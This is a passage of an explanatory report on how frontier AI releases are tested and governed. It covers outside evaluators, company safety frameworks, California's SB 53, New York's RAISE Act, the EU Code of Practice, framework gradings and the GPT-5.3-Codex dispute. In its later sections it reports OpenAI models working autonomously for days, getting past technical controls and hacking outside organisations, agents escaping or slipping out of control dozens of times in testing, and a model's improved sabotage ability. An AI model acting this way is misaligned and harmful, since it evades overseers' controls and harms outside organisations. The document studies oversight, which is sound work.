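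Private evaluators depend on the companies too. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as it discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves another, because an evaluator that angers a company may not get access to its next model.

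Contracts can restrict evaluators further. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the work. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on private information. METR therefore warned that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports have a firmer right to publish. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

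METR also ran a pilot assessment covering four companies early in 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose. A reader of the report commented that a company could have left the process at any time without the public knowing. If so, the companies that remained may have had less to hide than any that left.

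### What the companies publish

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked area, its reasons for the decision, and any other decisive information. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI adds information about safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this "where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety, and it does not promise to mark what it has removed. It publishes these details in a system card or similar report at launch, separately from the reports the law requires.

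System cards can also change after a release. OpenAI (2026) amended its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 to reflect updated alignment tests, and again on September 29 to cover a new product. A change log records both amendments, so readers can tell which information came later.

Google's framework does not commit Google to publishing test results when it releases a model. Google aims to inform governments if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Because its rules already forbid the external release of such a model, the clause applies mainly to models Google has not released, or to released models that turn out to be more dangerous than it thought. If Google decides its safeguards are good enough, the framework does not require it to tell anyone.

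Anthropic can redact the public version of a Risk Report for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

A reader could use these documents to check whether a company's argument makes sense, but usually not to reconstruct its decision. For Heron, OpenAI's promises would cover the score of 71%, the new filter and the reasons for release. They don't specifically cover the warning level of 60%, the outside biologists' disagreement, the efficacy threshold for the filter or the estimate of residual risk. OpenAI can also leave out the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Without this information, the reader can't tell whether Heron passed comfortably or narrowly.

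Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to explaining a release decision because Anthropic has to weigh the risks against the benefits in them. However, Anthropic may release a model between two reports.

### Time, retesting and a duty to wait

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 business days before the release, whereas AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. None of the three frameworks sets a minimum testing period or specifies which version of the model testers must receive. None requires the company to let testers check a fix or to wait for their results.

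If companies had to wait until outside testers finished, a slow or overworked institute could hold up a release indefinitely, and September's dispute shows that a government might use such a power for reasons other than safety. A fixed window would avoid most of this. A company could give outsiders the near-final model 20 business days before releasing any flagship above the High level, reserve the last few days for retesting repaired safeguards, and release the model when the time ran out. If the testers had not finished, as Apollo had not with Opus 4.6, they could state publicly on the day of the release what they still didn't know.

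## What laws and government agreements require before release

Governments could require the outside tests and waiting periods that the companies leave optional. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable models, and the White House has an agreement with six companies. These rules make parts of the voluntary frameworks mandatory, but none sets a level of danger at which a model fails.

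| Regime | Does it require testing before release? | Does it set a pass mark? | Can anyone block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only indirectly, because developers must follow their own frameworks | No | The act gives nobody that power |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that follow the Code | No, but companies must set their own criteria in advance | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
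| White House accord | Not in the deadlines announced so far | Not so far | No, because the commitments are voluntary |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

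1. publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the review of test results before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
2. publish a report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played;
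3. comply with its own framework.

The law requires a developer to summarize whatever assessments its framework calls for, but it doesn't prescribe any tests. The developer can publish the summary in a system card on launch day, which leaves the public no time to object before the release. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can share a model with testers before the summary is due.

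A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaching the third duty with GPT-5.3-Codex. This duty changes the status of the companies' promises more than the other duties do, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework guarantees 20 days of testing for each flagship model and another's guarantees "appropriate" testing. If both test for ten days, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

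A company can also rewrite its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could loosen a rule on March 1, release a model on March 5 and publish the change on March 31. The law doesn't specify which version the company must follow in the meantime.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. An earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. A company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could presumably comply by describing very limited use.

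The rules on honesty may matter more than the penalties for breaking a framework. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When it redacts a required document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The redaction rules go beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains no promise to mark redactions.

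SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential, so outside experts can't check them.

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is about the same as the one in OpenAI's legal document, but its definition counts cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely supervised a model while it attacked a power grid, the attack might fall outside this part of the definition, even though Google's cyber threshold covers such help.

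### New York's RAISE Act

In October 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that similar laws in two large states would better withstand attempts to override them with federal law.

Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The version they first passed prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have governed the release itself, although people could have disagreed about which risks were unreasonable. The amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The developer must publish a framework, follow it, and issue a report at release.

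New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any release in 2026.

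### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the code's chapter on safety and security, which covers "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Every company that signs must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

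The Code requires a full risk assessment before a company places a model on the market. The company identifies the risks, analyzes them with tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

#### Deciding what risk is acceptable

A company must write its acceptance criteria into its framework and justify them. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It must judge both each risk separately and the overall risk.

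The company may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the company chooses the acceptable level itself, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. The company can also express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" instead of probabilities. One company could therefore accept a risk that another would reject, and both could comply if their justifications satisfied the regulator.

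#### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report contains:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- an account of how the company made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it;
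- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test.

The AI Office receives much more information than the public. For Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier chapters, the office should receive the estimate of residual risk and an explanation of how the company scored the 71% result. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

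The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the office does not have to approve it. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. A company that released a model on Monday, March 1, 2027, could submit the full test results on March 22, after three weeks of public use.

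#### Independent evaluation and "similarly safe" models

The Code also requires testing by independent outside evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators are supposed to get adequate access and time, and the Code's benchmark of 20 business days also applies to them. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which would be hard to defend as adequate if no other evaluator had longer.

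After a release, companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. METR had no such protection when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model counts as similarly safe for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

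1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight tests, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk.
3. No other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The earlier model must usually have undergone a full assessment, but models released before the Code was published on July 10, 2025 can also qualify if nothing suggests that their risks are unacceptable.

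Suppose Heron's developer wants to sell a cheaper version that scores 69% on the troubleshooting test, compared with Heron's 71%. If it has the same safeguards and tools as Heron, it probably needs no new outside evaluation for biological risk. If the developer also connects it to laboratory equipment, it could cause harm in a new way and would no longer qualify for this exemption.

The Code has a clearer rule than Google's framework for existing models that gain new tools. If a company deliberately changes a model's tools in a way that materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks, it must finish a new full assessment before offering the change to customers. Google's framework lacks this trigger, but Google accepted it by signing the Code.

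#### Who has signed and who enforces it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. It must still comply with the AI Act, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported, but it has to show compliance in another way. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

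The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for its own evaluations and order a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a single violation.

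The Commission's strongest power is to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", which a spokesman said in September 2026 it could do in extreme cases (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work well for a model that people use through an online service, but it would do little about published weights, because people who had downloaded them could keep using them.

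The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests to the two companies covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, and that the office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

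These incidents may show where the EU's powers end. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Code's safety chapter applies during development, and companies that signed it agreed to continue developing a model only if the risks were acceptable. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a company could dispute a fine for something an unreleased model did.

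### How companies turn these duties into text

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet both sets of rules, is often worded more loosely than the Code.

| What the Code requires | What OpenAI's public text contains |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers for all four named risks | Tiers for three, and an "exploratory" approach to manipulation |
| Independent outside evaluation, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
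| Lighter tests at trigger points that the company describes and justifies | OpenAI "may from time to time" run such tests, with two examples of triggers |
| Estimates of when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far | No estimates |

The clearest problem is that OpenAI's public summary has no tiers for manipulation. The Code lets companies use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four it names, which include manipulation. OpenAI may well have put more in the complete framework it has to give the AI Office, so the public summary does not prove a violation.

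In California, however, the framework that OpenAI must comply with is the one it publishes. That duty adds little where the framework says only that OpenAI "may" consult outsiders, because such a statement is almost impossible to violate. The framework's rule against deploying a model with unacceptable residual risk is firmer. If internal records showed that OpenAI had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, the Attorney General would have a strong case.

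Some of OpenAI's strictest promises appear only in its Preparedness Framework, including the promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. SB 53 leaves unclear whether breaking this promise would violate the law. OpenAI could argue that it would not, because the company has designated a different document as its legal framework. The Attorney General could reply that the Preparedness Framework also fits the law's definition, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

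Anthropic also separates its legal duties from its voluntary commitments. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, loss of control and cyberattacks. The voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Separate documents let a company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one, but courts may not enforce the company's best-known promises as a result.

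METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a fuller answer to the Code could look like. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and left blanks for companies to fill in. Its example tiers are much easier to test than OpenAI's:

- A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.
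- A model reaches the tier for AI research if it can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.
- A model presumably reaches the chemical and biological tier if it performs about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence shows otherwise.

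METR also attaches safeguards to each tier. Before releasing a model in the chemical and biological tier, the developer must verify that thousands of hours of attacks can't produce a universal jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards in general. Before using a model in the AI research tier internally, the developer needs a safety case approved by a governance board and an outside organization. Lighter tests could take place each time effective compute doubles, after each round of post-training and before a model gets new tools.

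METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient and that the document isn't necessarily its ideal framework. METR also left the manipulation tier blank, which suggests OpenAI's difficulty with that risk is real. But the draft shows companies could write much more precise rules for the other three risks, even if they had to revise the numbers as tests improved.

### The White House accord and federal review

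The main federal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

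These deadlines concern how a company organizes its safety work, and neither makes a particular model's release depend on a test result. California dropped its audit requirement, so auditors could still fill a gap by checking whether companies followed their own frameworks. But if the January standards only require a company to have a procedure for reviewing test results, all three frameworks described here would probably pass already.

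Federal officials also test some models before release, as CAISI did with Claude Opus 4.6. In September, the White House requested first access to new models. Such requests influence companies that want good relations with the government, but they don't give officials a legal right to stop a release. Informal arrangements can also change quickly, and the administration dropped this request within weeks.

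Federal agreements could weaken state law. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

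This argument goes further than accusing OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Under SB 53, a company largely decides for itself which safeguards are adequate, and the state checks whether it did what it promised. If a court ruled on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, it would be applying a standard the company had not written. The case also concerns an unreleased model, so a ruling against OpenAI could push companies to secure their models before internal testing, well before most of their release rules apply.

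## How outside assessors score the frameworks and whether companies have followed them

Researchers and watchdogs have made most of the public assessments of the frameworks, because courts and regulators have only just begun to deal with them. Some grade a framework's text against a list of good practices, while others compare what a company did with what it had promised.

### The 2025 study of twelve frameworks

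Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the most detailed grading, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. The team worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, and took its 65 criteria from an earlier proposal led by one of its members, Siméon Campos. That proposal adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

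The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, the team gave more weight to the criteria it considered more important. It scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary answer. Saying that a company "may consider" something earned less than committing to do it. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team also published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

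| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
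| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The last row shows a hypothetical company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing text their competitors have already published.

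Small differences in the table mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a disagreement over whether one deserved 25% or 50% would change the overall score by about 0.4 points. Three such disagreements could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI, the graders' organization, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The team disclosed this, but the help probably gave G42 a better idea of what the graders were looking for.

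### Scores for testing and release decisions

The study's ideal framework links tests to decisions through explicit if-then rules. The company first states the most risk it will accept. It then pairs each warning level for a model's abilities with a standard the model's safeguards must meet, and explains why meeting that standard keeps the risk within the limit. For Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier chapters, the rule might be that once it scores 60% on the troubleshooting test, hired attackers must fail to extract a usable protocol in 500 hours. If the safeguards fell short, the company would pause.

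Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, although the criteria allow a qualitative answer, such as a scenario. Analysis and evaluation was the weakest group of criteria overall, and even the imaginary company scored only 39% on it.

Scores for release decisions were also low. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies were unclear about who made the final decision or had a veto. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

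For example, the team's criterion on unknown risks scores whether a company commits to searching for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, such as by having experts probe a model without a fixed set of harms in mind. A framework that never mentions this scores 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it scores 10%. To reach 25%, a company must show some evidence that it has thought about how to carry out the search.

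Every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon, G42 and Nvidia scored this low because none of them describes a search aimed at finding new categories of danger. Amazon and G42 suggest that attacks by their testers may reveal new risks, and Nvidia says that it may test for "emerging risks". OpenAI promises to review the areas it tracks "periodically or when we learn significant new information", but that didn't raise its score above 10%.

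### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published newer grades in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and has a section on safety frameworks, with the same four groups as the SaferAI study. Seven outside experts read the evidence the institute had collected up to June 3, gave letter grades using their own weights, and wrote justifications. The institute then averaged the grades.

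Anthropic received a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, had given the three leading companies a C+ each and Meta and xAI a D+ each.

Anthropic's grade rose after it dropped one of its most important promises, to keep risks acceptably low. The panel noticed the change, since the 2026 index recommends that Anthropic reverse the weakening of its commitment to pause. The experts may have given more weight to the company's new Risk Reports and external reviews, but this can't be confirmed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

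The index also considers more than published frameworks. The Chinese company Z.ai hasn't published a safety framework but received a D- in that category, largely because of the regulations it operates under. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it is unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

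Both gradings are partly out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. Google replaced its framework in April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework hasn't changed, so OpenAI is the only one of the three leading companies whose SaferAI score still applies to a current document, though the score doesn't cover its later Frontier Governance Framework. The July index came too early to cover version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

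### A weak process or a brief document?

A low score in the SaferAI study could mean that a company manages risk badly, or only that it has written little about how it manages risk. The scores don't distinguish between these cases, because the team deliberately excluded system cards, research papers and everything the companies do in private.

Google's 12% for governance supports the second explanation. Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, but the study did not count the separate report in which Google describes it. Rankings also change when assessors look beyond the frameworks. Meta scored one point higher than Google in this study, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that considers more kinds of evidence, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments.

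The standard may also suit AI poorly. Ziosi and colleagues found that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often don't match established risk management and may undermine it. A company that follows a sensible new practice could lose points because aviation has no equivalent. The SaferAI team calls its benchmark aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field.

Some of the missing answers would be short, which supports the first explanation. A company that had decided who can veto a release could say so in one sentence, so its silence suggests that it either hasn't decided or wants to remain free to change its mind. An unwritten rule is also easier to drop under commercial pressure, because nobody outside the company would notice.

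xAI is an example of what can happen. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final version without them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing its test results. In this case a thin document went with weak practice.

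A low score is therefore good evidence that a company has made few commitments outsiders can hold it to, but weaker evidence that its staff do poor work. A high score doesn't show that a company's processes are good, because the study records only whether the company promises them. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them so high that no model ever reached them. Finding out whether a framework works requires looking at what the company did when a rule became inconvenient.

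### Late tests and missing documents

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses. These included the two mentioned earlier, finishing a round of tests three days late and running tests without basic prompting techniques. Anthropic had also failed to meet its scaling buffer, a safety margin meant to ensure that a somewhat larger model wouldn't cross a threshold before the next tests. The company judged that the lapses had posed little risk.

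The three-day delay hardly matters, especially since Anthropic used the time to improve the tests. The other two problems are more serious together, because a buffer exists partly to make up for weak elicitation. Outsiders could not easily have discovered either one, so a company that has published no such list may have a better record than Anthropic or may have problems it hasn't disclosed.

Two disputes in 2025 were over documents that outsiders could see were missing. In one, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March without a model card, then published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that full documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Critics replied that people were already using it. Google's Frontier Safety Framework didn't promise test results at release, so critics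 couldn't say Google had broken it. They relied instead on Google's broader transparency promises to governments, including those made in Seoul.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the next day covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, so the "frontier" label can also affect whether a model has to be tested. A company can reasonably exempt a minor model, but OpenAI both wanted this exemption and decided whether the model qualified.

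In both disputes, the company argued that the promise did not apply to the release. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2026, when the stakes were much higher.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It exceeded the warning level on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. On one, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out.

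The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework requires at that level. The group also accused OpenAI of breaking the law, because California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the case could become the first test of the law.

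#### The disputed clause

The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. Condensed, it reads as follows.

| Capability threshold | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High: the model removes bottlenecks that limit cyber operations | Attackers could automate and multiply existing attacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass OpenAI's technical controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks | Security controls; protection against misuse for external deployment; "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment"; support for cyberdefense |

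Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to cause a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The row mentions it in the risks column but not the safeguards column.

The clause concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI. If OpenAI broke it, it did so through its own staff's use of the model. Selling the model to customers without these safeguards would not in itself have violated the clause.

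#### The two readings

The Midas Project reads the text to mean that a model at the High level needs every safeguard in the last column. The only condition on the requirement for misalignment safeguards is large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, agreed and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI reads the condition in the middle column as also applying to the last column. On this reading, the misalignment safeguards address the second risk, which arises only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards weren't required.

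OpenAI's reading fits the clause's purpose, because a model that is good at hacking but soon loses track of what it is doing would have trouble escaping OpenAI's controls. The rest of the framework also helps explain why this safeguard appears in the cybersecurity row but not the biology row, where the table lists no comparable risk from the model itself.

The wording favors the Midas Project, however. The other safeguards in the column clearly apply to every model at the High level, and nothing marks this one as an exception. A second table in the framework also deals directly with long-range autonomy. If a model has this ability and is High in any tracked area, the table lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response. The clause in the cybersecurity row would largely repeat that entry if it applied only to autonomous models, although the entry calls for a report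 and is only a potential response.

#### How the ambiguity arose

Part of the problem is that OpenAI put safeguards and the reasons for them in separate columns, without saying whether the reasons were also conditions.

In its 2025 revision, version 2, OpenAI split up the earlier framework's single tracked category for autonomy, Model Autonomy. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and made long-range autonomy a Research Category. This created a deeper problem because, on OpenAI's reading, a required safeguard depends on long-range autonomy, for which the framework sets no threshold. Nobody had to settle what the clause meant until a model reached High in cybersecurity, almost ten months after the revision.

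#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy tests. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI also conceded in a system card note that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had "recently realized" that readers might think the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy, and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Version 2 is still the current text, so the clause has not changed.

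According to the system card, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would need to show. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the clause required misalignment safeguards, because if it did, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it already had them.

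#### Whether the model was autonomous

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the model's autonomy was uncertain. OpenAI had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the complex, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models but rarely acted deceptively.

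OpenAI acted as though the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. It couldn't measure long-range autonomy well either, but it assumed the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, then under its own reading of the clause it would have needed the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI could give two reasons for leaving out a safeguard against a model that hides its behavior, but both are weak. The first is that its framework doesn't require such caution for Research Categories. The second is that assuming a model has every ability OpenAI can't measure would make the condition meaningless. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

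The legal question is also unresolved. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, so it could not have used that document in February to argue that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Later allegations against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack in July reopened the dispute. OpenAI said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model. They had worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said the model "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

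The attack involved newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But it means OpenAI's February argument would probably not excuse missing safeguards in July. The attack was also close to the danger the clause describes, since the models got past technical controls while OpenAI was using them internally.

Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, which should have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development. Johnston agreed but saw a possible loophole, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not say whether it considered the models Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after its review.

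In September the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, this time based on the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any major model since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project said OpenAI had now broken the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

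That answer works better for some risks than for others. Readers can roughly infer the upper tiers for biological, chemical and cyber threats from the High and Critical ratings in a system card, but they can't infer a tier for loss of control because it has no such rating. If OpenAI assigned that tier privately, the dispute is about what SB 53 requires it to publish. If it never assigned one, it skipped a step in its own legal framework.

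In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the Hugging Face attack, California's Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The state says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

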